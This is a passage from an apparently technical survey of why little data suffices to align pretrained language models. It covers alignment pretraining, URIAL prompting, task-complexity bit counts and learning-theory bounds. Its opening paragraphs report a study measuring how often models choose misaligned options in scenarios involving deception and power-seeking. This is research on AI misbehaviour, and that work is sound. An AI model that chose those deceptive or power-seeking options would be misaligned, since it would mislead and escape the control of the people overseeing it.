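Identical post-training thus left some models choosing the misaligned option 9% of the time and others 43%. The models were all the same size, so size can't explain the difference. A base model's score did not reliably predict its score after post-training. The model trained on text about bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining scored worse than the unchanged model before post-training and considerably better after it. The researchers suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. If so, a model need not already behave well to be a good starting point for alignment.

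The size of the effect is less certain. Each question has two options, and the researchers averaged the results over both orderings of the options, so random guessing would give 50%. The unchanged base model's 45% is close to that and may reflect confusion about the question more than a tendency to misbehave. The researchers also trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, and their error bars cover differences in prompt wording but not random variation between training runs.

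Overlap between the synthetic documents and the test is a serious rival explanation. Each scenario that had synthetic documents had about 2,800 of each kind on average. Results on the held-back scenarios show that the models didn't just memorise answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so the two sets probably have a lot in common. The models improved much less when the researchers instead used fiction with admirable AI characters. The researchers accept that the close match between the synthetic documents and the test may be the main reason for the difference. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on a separate personality test.

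The synthetic documents came from models such as GPT-5 Mini and Olmo 3 Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Pretraining on their writing brings in other developers' alignment work, so it is hard to say whether the result should count as pretraining or as an indirect form of alignment. Adding these documents is not the only way to align a model. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, made the misaligned choice 7.7% of the time after its own post-training, although it differs in too many ways for a fair comparison.

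The best time to introduce such text is also unclear. In *Alignment Pretraining*, inserting it late changed the base models most, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports the safest behaviour under ordinary use when interventions begin in the middle of pretraining. The two papers used different interventions and tests, and the second measured how often attacks on the base model succeed.

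Neither of them varied the number of preference labels, so they show that the starting point affects the result of alignment, but not that a better start reduces the data needed. Showing that would require training each of the six models above on increasing numbers of preference pairs and measuring how many each needed to reach a given score.

Even the value of a single preference pair may depend on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* estimates each pair's influence, meaning how much training on it changes the model's performance on separate validation data, and finds that a pair that helps one model may harm another. This makes it risky to select pairs with an outside reward model, as Deng and colleagues partly did. The finding also fits the view that the starting point matters, but models can differ in size, architecture and earlier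 post-training as well as in pretraining, and it doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

### Aligning a base model with a prompt

If the base model already has nearly everything it needs, it should be possible to get good behaviour from it without changing any weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL, which puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every question. These tokens describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then give three example questions with answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how to get a suspect to confess without violating his rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive. All three answers start with a friendly opening, give a detailed list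 where one is useful, and end with a short summary.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the average over helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety.

| Base model | Simple question template | URIAL, three examples | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
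| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with ordinary examples in a plain style. It scored 3.72 when the researchers retrieved the examples most similar to each question from a collection of 800,000, still well below its score with URIAL's three fixed examples. Its safety score rose from 1.57 with the simple template to 4.29 with three URIAL examples and 4.97 with eight.

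These scores are impressive, but the judges agree with the method partly because the researchers modelled the style of their examples on ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used models from the same family to grade the results. People agreed with the automatic judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, which supports the scores, although human judges can also favour that style. Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

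The experiment also doesn't change pretraining in a controlled way. Llama 2 70B did better than Llama 2 7B, but it is ten times larger, and Mistral 7B differs from both in more than its data. The base models' pretraining data may also have included assistant conversations, since web text from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contains many of them. If so, three examples may be enough to elicit a style that appeared thousands of times in that data.

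An older result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Askell and colleagues, writing a year before ChatGPT, gave their base models a prompt with 14 invented conversations. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They must have learned this from other text, perhaps polite human conversation or stories about helpful machines.

A method called AlignEZ also avoids new human preference labels. The model generates its own preference pairs, and AlignEZ uses them to adjust the model's internal vectors while it answers. The reported gains are up to 19.9% on general alignment tasks. Such gains would be hard to achieve if the model had no usable information about which answers are better, but we can't tell from the gains alone where that information came from.

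### Comparing models token by token

Lin and colleagues also examined what tuning had changed. They had an aligned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens ranked below the top three mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, mostly appeared where the two models agreed. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

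This is less direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the researchers take it to be, because the base model never has to write an answer on its own. At every position, it continues an answer that the aligned model has begun well. In a 300-token answer, an agreement rate of 77.7% leaves about 67 positions where the base model would have chosen a different token, and a single different choice near the beginning can lead to a different answer. Changing one word can also reverse an answer's meaning, as with "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that".

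Any two competent models of English should also show high agreement, because grammar and the preceding words often leave little choice about the next word. Comparing two unrelated base models would show how much of the 77.7% comes from this. Without that comparison, it is difficult to tell whether 77.7% is high.

The two models differ most at the start of an answer and less as it goes on. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern between a model trained with DPO and its reference model. They then trained on truncated responses from preference datasets. Before DPO, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a win rate of 21.5% on a chat benchmark, corrected for answer length. DPO on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and DPO on the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. DPO on only the first quarter gave no improvement, with a win rate of 21.1%.

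Early tokens evidently carry much of what DPO learns from these datasets, but this may not be because pretraining has already taught the model the rest. The opening of an answer sets its language, tone and approach, and any model that continues it will tend to stay consistent. The reference model in the token comparison had also already learnt from demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't directly test a base model. The averages hide some losses as well. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the first 40% of each response in one dataset, its overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70% while its accuracy on reasoning improved. They warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

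### Drift back towards pretraining

Further training after alignment can also show how much a model still depends on its starting point. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that when such training disturbs an aligned model, the model tends to keep the patterns of its pretraining data and lose those of its alignment data, which the paper calls elasticity. The paper measures how well the model compresses each dataset, which reflects how well it predicts the text, and finds that the change in compression is inversely related to the size of the dataset. The effect was stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 130 times as large as its post-training data, so such a disturbance would affect the model's fit to the post-training data far more.

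This fits the idea that alignment makes a small change to something pretraining has built. It also means that behaviour learnt from a small alignment dataset may be easy to lose, which is a drawback of needing little data. But the explanation depends on the amount of data, not on what the pretraining text contains. Neural networks often forget earlier training when they learn something new, and they may simply forget a small dataset more easily. The theory also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments did not follow models systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

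If how long behaviour lasts depends on the amount of training, good behaviour learnt during pretraining should last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some support for this, since its models kept their improved behaviour after further training on harmless material. The improvement is not permanent, however. A model trained on text about good AI behaviour only in its last billion tokens went from 0.9% misaligned choices to 9.4% after ordinary post-training. The researchers attribute the increase to safety data that covered misuse by people but not the deception and power-seeking in their test.

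## Counting the information that adaptation adds

The number of examples is a crude measure, because a long demonstration and a single preference label each count as one. Counting bits avoids this problem and lets researchers test directly whether a short addition is enough to adapt a pretrained model.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) interprets the number of parameters that fine-tuning needs for a task as the length of the shortest description of that task, given the pretrained model. It predicts that better pretraining shortens this description.

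### The shortest program that does the task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. A task T consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule that scores each output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score reaches a target s:

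C(T, s) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ s }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of the word problems it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights θ:

C(T, s | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ s }

Such a program can run the model, put text in front of the question or train the model further. Access to θ can't increase the complexity, because a program can always ignore it. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task at that score. A model is (b, s)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits reaches score s.

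The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small b and a high s. The researchers don't say how small or how high, but plot score against program length. This removes part of the disagreement about LIMA, because a small addition may be enough for one score and far too small for a higher one.

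No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every task. The estimates here use Python and don't count the code in its libraries. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a constant can matter when the totals are only a few thousand bits.

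### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

Suppose we want a base model to explain the Moon landing and similar topics in plain words. One possible program contains a few good demonstrations in compressed form. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers new questions. Arithmetic coding compresses the demonstrations using the model's probabilities, so a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability 99% takes about 0.014 bits. A plain answer therefore takes few bits to store if the model already assigns it a high probability. We compress each batch using the model trained on the previous batches, so later examples tend to take fewer bits.

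A program can also leave the weights unchanged and store a compressed prompt, which contains worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, as in URIAL. Or it can store an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. At 16 bits per weight, an adapter with a million weights takes 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. One variant reduces the size by learning how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them.

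Every length includes the Python script, but running time doesn't count, so a program may fine-tune for hours. This makes stored data an efficient way to describe a change in weights. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compressed the weight change from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, with little loss of performance. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is 3 × 10^9 bits. The largest training set in the task-complexity experiments takes only 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the fine-tuning can be a hundred times shorter than one that stores the compressed weight change.

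### What short programs achieve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. In most experiments they used the models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the later text training in which Olmo 3's developers included instruction data. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), translating English to French, and obeying simple rules such as "do not use commas" (IFEval).

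Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Most of these bits encode the Python script. Running the base model with an empty prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement in mathematics took only about 1,400 more. That is far too few to teach a model English and arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and the extra bits mainly got the model to use it. This is strong evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis on this task, at this score.

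Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B gained 6 more percentage points, reaching 78.4%, with a program 275 times as long (about 1.2 million bits), and even longer programs hardly helped. On IFEval, the task closest to alignment, the models needed slightly more than 10^7 bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. Prompts worked best at the shortest program lengths, fine-tuning on stored examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

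All of this concerns the conditional complexity, which is the program length needed when the model is available. Nobody has measured how long a program must be without the model, so the amount of information about the task that the model contains is also unknown. A program could include all of Olmo3-32B, which takes about 5 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits per weight, but a specialised solver for school mathematics might be far shorter. If a task has a short program even without the model, a short program with the model is little evidence that pretraining explains the data efficiency.

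### Random, pretrained and post-trained weights

The researchers applied the same methods to models with random weights and to post-trained models. This is close to the comparison the explanation requires, between a pretrained model and an equally large network without pretraining. The table gives the best scores they report and the program length at which the pretrained model reached its best score.

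| Model and task | Random weights | Pretrained | Post-trained | Program length for the pretrained model's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | – | 5 × 10^6 bits |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | – | 2.5 × 10^7 bits |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | – | 58.4% | 82.8% | 5 × 10^10 bits |
| SmolLM3, IFEval | – | 49.6% | 70.5% | – |

Without pretraining, a network solves almost no GSM8K problems even after training on 395,000 examples, so the architecture and training algorithm cannot supply all of the useful bias. This is a weak test, though, because a network with random weights has to learn English from mathematics problems. The 26.6% score on IFEval probably reflects rules that a meaningless answer can satisfy, such as avoiding commas.

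Post-training made short programs much more effective. Beyond about 10^4 bits, extra length made little difference to the post-trained models, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 500 times that length for its best GSM8K score and 2,500 times for IFEval. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But they acknowledge that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. The weights therefore already contained some of the information that a longer program would otherwise have had to supply.

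The upper bounds can also be very loose. SmolLM3's best GSM8K program is about as long as the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so it seems to store a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that stored the training set and repeated the training run could in principle produce the same weights with about 3 × 10^7 bits, less than a thousandth of the length. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from how hard it is to find short programs for the pretrained model.

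### Bits absorbed during training

The length of a program does not show whether fine-tuning has taught a model something new or brought out an existing ability. The rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues measured left the same question open. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to answer it by counting the useful information a model absorbs from its training labels:

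EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here ℓ is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label yᵢ just before training on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If 1,000 labels average 0.9 bits each on the first pass and L_test is 0.6 bits, the excess description length is 300 bits. With random labels, the excess is about zero because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

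This quantity per example should fall as the dataset grows when training brings out an existing ability, but it may rise at first when training teaches a new one. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This supports the view that earlier training reduces how much information later training must add. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families, finds that a few bits in a single example can be enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. The theory covers training on demonstrations and other labelled answers, but Donoway and colleagues say that preference optimisation needs further work.

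The number of bits needed also depends on the model being trained. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters and looked for the smallest version that kept 90% of the improvement on new data. The same datasets required different sizes on different base models, and the ranking of datasets by required size also changed. The base models differed in size and architecture as well as pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause. The required size also grew when the training data contained more distinct material, even with the same amount of training.

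A trained adapter can contain information that harms the model's performance. When David and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with mismatched explanations, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%. An adapter's full size is therefore a poor measure of how much information the behaviour requires.

### From few bits to few labels

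Adaptation can add very few bits to a model and still require many labels. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. They used reinforcement learning on about 7,500 problems with known answers. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, or about 90,000 scored attempts in total.

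The model had already gone through post-training, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Part of the gain may also come from format, because the model scores 88.2% before this training in another evaluation they cite. But training 13 parameters raised its average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* starts from models that have only been pretrained. According to its abstract, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, while closing 95% of it takes thousands or tens of thousands.

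Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise measure the final program, not the procedure that finds it. They trained every adapter on a full dataset, with 395,000 examples for mathematics, 100,000 for translation and 37,000 for instruction following. By contrast, programs that store a few demonstrations, as few as eight, train the model on those alone. These runs show that a few demonstrations can work in practice, but a theory would have to predict this before anyone tests the model on new problems.

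The finite-class bound shows how much a short program helps with that. There are 2^4358 programs of 4,358 bits, so ln|H| is about 3,021, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the bound gives

n = (3,021 + 3.7) / 0.005 ≈ 605,000 examples

This is about 30 million times smaller than the 18 trillion comparisons from counting every setting of an 8-billion-parameter model. It is still 80 times the number of GSM8K training problems and more than twice the size of the Olmo 3 preference set. Each further bit adds about 139 examples, so the 5 × 10^6 bits behind Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K score would require nearly 700 million examples.

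With 260,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap between training and true error of at most 0.076 for a 4,358-bit program, compared with 413 for the full set of weights. With LIMA's 1,000 examples, the limit for the program is 1.23, which is vacuous because error rates can't differ by more than 1. If the Python script is fixed in advance, only the remaining bits count, and the number of examples required falls to about 91,000 if the program is a prompt and 212,000 if it stores training data.

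If a program stores its n training examples at c bits each, ln|H| grows in proportion to n, and the guaranteed gap stays above √(c ln 2 / 2) however large n becomes. The guarantee is already vacuous at 3 bits per example, and the mathematics set takes about 76. A useful guarantee requires measuring the error on many examples that the program doesn't store.

A better prior can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's probability for each prompt as the prior, so natural-sounding prompts take fewer bits to specify than random strings of the same length. For a model that classifies photographs by matching them to text, the paper guarantees an error of at most 32% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. This bound is within 6 percentage points of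 the actual error.

That guarantee relied on plenty of data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) note in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that this approach gives vacuous bounds with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They made the prior more informative by first telling the language model that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" then took only 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits, to encode. With 160 labelled comments, they obtained an upper bound of 46.8% on the error, while the measured test error was 11.2%. Description length can therefore yield a non-vacuous bound from a small dataset, although this bound was barely non-vacuous and the task was simple enough to state in four words.

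Preference labels also limit how quickly a model can learn. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, and about half a bit if it is wrong 10% of the time. One label can remove many bits of uncertainty if it happens to rule out all but one of the possible rules, as Donoway and colleagues point out, but they are wrong to suggest that a label with little entropy can do this on average. Choosing among 2^1,400 equally plausible programs therefore takes at least about 1,400 perfect preference labels, or one per bit. The finite-class bound gives about 139 labels per bit at 5% precision, and program length alone is not enough to tell where between these two rates real preference training lies.

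Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test a preference task, so the program length for "answer as people would prefer" is unknown. Their definition would also make this length easy to underestimate because it uses the average score. A program can leave out the right response to a problem that arises once in 10,000 prompts and lose at most 0.01 percentage points.

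## Why a pretrained model is hard to describe in a theorem

Program length doesn't show which property of a pretrained model makes a short addition enough to align it. A theorem that explained this would need a premise that holds for models from real training runs, which is hard to find for several reasons.

### Weights without a formula, text without a distribution

For simple models, we can write a formula for the trained weights. In linear regression, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y, least squares gives the weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy whenever the inverse exists. This formula shows how the weights depend on the data and how quickly the error falls with more examples. We have no such formula for a language model, whose weights come from a very long series of small updates, each depending on all the earlier ones.

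*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that no concise theory predicts the large-scale results of training from the individual updates. Runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise. The agenda also lists ordinary engineering choices that theory doesn't yet explain, including batch sizes, momentum, learning-rate schedules and layer normalisation. A theorem that leaves these out may describe a different process from the one that produced the model.

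Although the weights of open models are public, nobody can reason from a list of 8 billion numbers. A proof needs a short statement about the weights, such as "similar prompts have similar embeddings", and we then need evidence that the statement is true.

The training text causes a similar problem, because theorems about learning usually start from a probability distribution that generates the data, and nobody can write one down for a mixture of web pages, books and code. Nobody can estimate it by counting how often each text appears, either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, so even trillions of tokens contain almost none of them. According to AISI, developers work hard to filter and annotate their corpora but still treat the final mixture as largely undifferentiated and have no precise language for the patterns in it.

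Theorists can replace the corpus with an artificial language that is simple enough to analyse, or leave the corpus unspecified and assume only that the model predicts it well. The second option is attractive because pretraining loss is a single number that developers already measure, but models with the same loss can differ in ways that matter for later training.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial languages in which they could calculate the correct probability of every token. One language came from a probabilistic grammar, which builds a sentence by expanding symbols into a tree. The models learnt to fill in a missing token rather than predict the next one. Their loss can't fall below the language's entropy (the unavoidable uncertainty about the missing token), which is 3.196 for the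 grammar.

The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the models' representations to identify symbols at two positions in the tree behind each sentence.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

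Both transformers have 235 million parameters. Adversarial training added an objective that made the representations less useful for later tasks while keeping the pretraining loss almost the same. The look-up table is a hypothetical model that represents a sentence by the correct probabilities. Its pretraining loss is the lowest possible, yet it did worst on both tasks.

Differences between ordinary models matter more in practice, since nobody would train a model adversarially unintentionally. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on a second artificial language and 2.0 on text sampled from OPT, a family of real language models. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. Ordinary training evidently favours useful representations in a way the loss doesn't measure.

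Liu and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A lower trace means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the adversarial one.

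They also proved that training can drift towards flat solutions. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a non-zero loss on individual examples, and the updates keep changing the weights after the average loss has reached its minimum. With a small enough learning rate, this noise slowly moves the weights through the set of optimal solutions towards flatter ones. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent that starts at an optimal solution, and it assumes that the optimal solutions form a smooth surface. The experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW.

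For one toy language, they also proved that flatness makes a later task easy to learn. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to fill in one missing bracket. A one-layer transformer can do this with two neurons that count brackets, or with a combination of many neurons that have random weights. Both solutions have zero pretraining loss. The later task is to count the surplus of one kind of bracket in an arbitrary string. The flattest solution uses the counting neurons, and with n labelled examples it solves the later task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is about 99.9% for ten examples.

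A similar theorem for preferences would be valuable because it would derive the number of labels needed from the pretraining objective. But this one concerns a language with two symbols and assumes that training has found the flattest solution. Liu and colleagues also note that reaching the minimum loss on real large-scale text would have taken too much computation to attempt. Flatness could matter less in models that stop well short of the minimum.

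### Guarantees that ignore the architecture

Contrastive learning, another kind of pretraining without labels, has a more developed theory. A network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same input and dissimilar ones to versions of different inputs. For a photograph, the alterations might be cropping and changing the colours. Several theories use the contrastive loss and properties of the data to bound the error of a later classifier, without referring to the network's architecture or training algorithm.

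*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which all such bounds fail. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and its label depends only on the first k entries. An alteration multiplies all the other entries by the same random number between 0 and 1. This looks ideal because it changes only entries that don't affect the label.

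| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a later linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Small neural network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear function | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear function has the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy, while the spurious representation has the lowest possible loss and does no better than guessing.

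The spurious representation exists because the alterations never change a sign, so each altered version could have come from only one input. The loss therefore depends only on how well the embeddings keep individual inputs apart. If we shuffle a good representation so that every input gets another input's embedding, the loss stays the same, but the embeddings no longer have anything to do with the labels.

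Saunshi and colleagues prove that a representation can have a low loss and still classify poorly whenever altered versions of different inputs don't overlap. With N equally likely inputs, half of them in each class, and d-dimensional embeddings, they show that for any representation there is one with a loss at least as low and a classification error of at least 1/2 − O(√(d log N / N)). A bound that depends only on the loss must also hold for that representation, so it is vacuous when N is much larger than d. Linear representations can't shuffle embeddings among inputs arbitrarily. For a variant of the contrastive loss, and a label equal to the input's first entry, they prove that a linear representation's error is at most 32k times the gap between its loss and the lowest loss of any linear representation.

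Real networks can fail in the same way. The researchers added a few pseudo-random pixels to each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image set, so that the pixels identified the photograph. Two modern architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, but their embeddings were almost useless for classification. The ResNet did not use the pixels and classified as well as before. In an experiment on news articles, the alterations deleted 30% of the tokens. A simple average of word embeddings was enough to identify an article's topic about 90% of the time. A transformer reached a very low contrastive loss but failed at the same task.

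The shuffling argument doesn't apply directly to language models, because next-token loss has only one best set of predictions, the true probabilities. A model therefore can't swap its predictions for two different prompts without increasing the loss. But these predictions don't determine the embeddings, as the bracket example shows, so a theorem about embeddings also needs a premise about the architecture or the training algorithm.

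HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, add such a premise. They show that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. More data may not remove the need for such a premise. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the data violate a diversity condition, no amount of data lets contrastive training recover the geometry of the underlying variables unless the model's structure restricts the possible solutions.

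### Classes and graphs from altered images

Two earlier theories of contrastive learning rule out the shuffled representation by assuming that altered versions of different inputs overlap. According to Saunshi and colleagues, Arora and colleagues (2019) effectively assumed that all inputs in a latent class have the same distribution of altered versions. Two versions of one dog photograph would then be statistically the same as versions of photographs of two different dogs, so training that pulls the pair together also pulls the whole class together, and a low contrastive loss leads to a good classifier. But a crop of one dog photograph can't be equally likely to have come from every other dog photograph, and the assumption builds the classes into the data before any learning starts.

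HaoChen and colleagues weakened this assumption in 2021. They treat every altered image as a point in a graph and link two points according to how often they arise from the same original. A crop of one dog's ear may look just like a crop of another's, which links the two photographs, and chains of such links can join all the dogs together. Their contrastive loss is

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

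where f gives the embedding, x and x⁺ are versions of the same original, and x⁻ is an independent altered image. Minimising this loss amounts to approximating the graph's normalised table of links with a matrix of low rank. The best embeddings therefore come from the table's leading eigenvectors, which is how spectral clustering finds groups in a graph. Here the useful structure really does follow from the pretraining objective.

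At the minimum loss, the error of a linear classifier is at most a constant times α/λ, where α is the chance of misjudging an image's class from an altered version and λ is an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If the embeddings have d dimensions, λ is large when any division of the graph into more than d pieces would break many links. If altered versions of different images don't overlap, the graph splits into as many pieces as there are images, λ is zero and the bound is infinite.

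Ordinary image alterations come close to this. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs in the same class an altered version came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also showed that if such a network errs with probability τ and there are far more images than dimensions, λ is at most about 2τ. If the 0.5% error rate held for the whole dataset, λ would be at most about 0.01, and the bound would multiply α by at least 100. Contrastive learning still works well on these photographs, so overlap can't be the full explanation.

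### From next-word prediction to a film review

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) start by observing that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. To decide whether a film review is positive, we can add "This movie is" to the end and look at the model's probabilities for the next word.

Suppose that in the training text, the next word after a certain review and these words is favourable, such as "good", 15% of the time, unfavourable, such as "boring", 5% of the time, and uninformative, such as "a" or "very", the other 80%. The favourable and unfavourable words have a total probability of 0.2, and the reciprocal of that is 5, so we give each favourable word a weight of +5, each unfavourable word −5 and every other word 0. Multiplying each word's probability by its weight and adding the results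 gives 5 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.5. This is above zero, so the classifier labels the review positive.

A task is (τ, B)-natural if some linear classifier of this kind, with no weight larger than B in magnitude, has a loss of at most τ when it uses the true next-word probabilities. The loss can be the hinge loss, which is never smaller than the error rate. In the example, B is 5 because the informative words make up a fifth of the probability. If the best possible classifier misjudges 1% of reviews, an informal argument in the paper puts τ at no more than 4%.

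The theorem then limits the loss when the classifier uses a language model's probabilities instead of the true ones:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is the amount by which the model's pretraining loss exceeds the minimum, and γ measures how common the task's texts are in the pretraining data. If one text in 1,000 is a review of this kind, and these reviews resemble the ones in the task, γ is 0.001.

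The proof works because misleading predictions increase the pretraining loss. Suppose the model gives our review a 9% chance of a favourable word and an 11% chance of an unfavourable one. The classifier's result falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so it wrongly labels the review negative. If the model is otherwise correct, this raises its expected pretraining loss at that position by about 0.037 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, a shift of 0.6 in the result raises the expected loss by at least 0.6² / (2 × 5²), or 0.0072 nats, whichever words are involved. A model with a small average excess loss can't make many such errors unless most of them are on film reviews, and dividing by γ allows for that worst case.

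With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.04 + √(2 × 25 × 0.01 / 0.001), or about 22.4, which is vacuous. Getting the second term down to 0.1 would require an excess loss of 0.0000002 nats. If the model's errors are unrelated to the kind of text, a refined version of the theorem can replace γ with a value near 1, so an excess loss of 0.0002 nats is enough. But nobody knows the minimum loss for real text, so nobody can check whether a model meets either requirement.

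The idea that classification is sentence completion is easier to check. Saunshi and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to classify sentences from film reviews. The table shows the accuracy they got with linear classifiers on different outputs of the model, and with fine-tuning all the weights.

| What the classifier used | Review alone | With a prompt added |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
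| Average of word vectors, weighted by probability | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| The model's embedding | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 91.4% | 92.3% |

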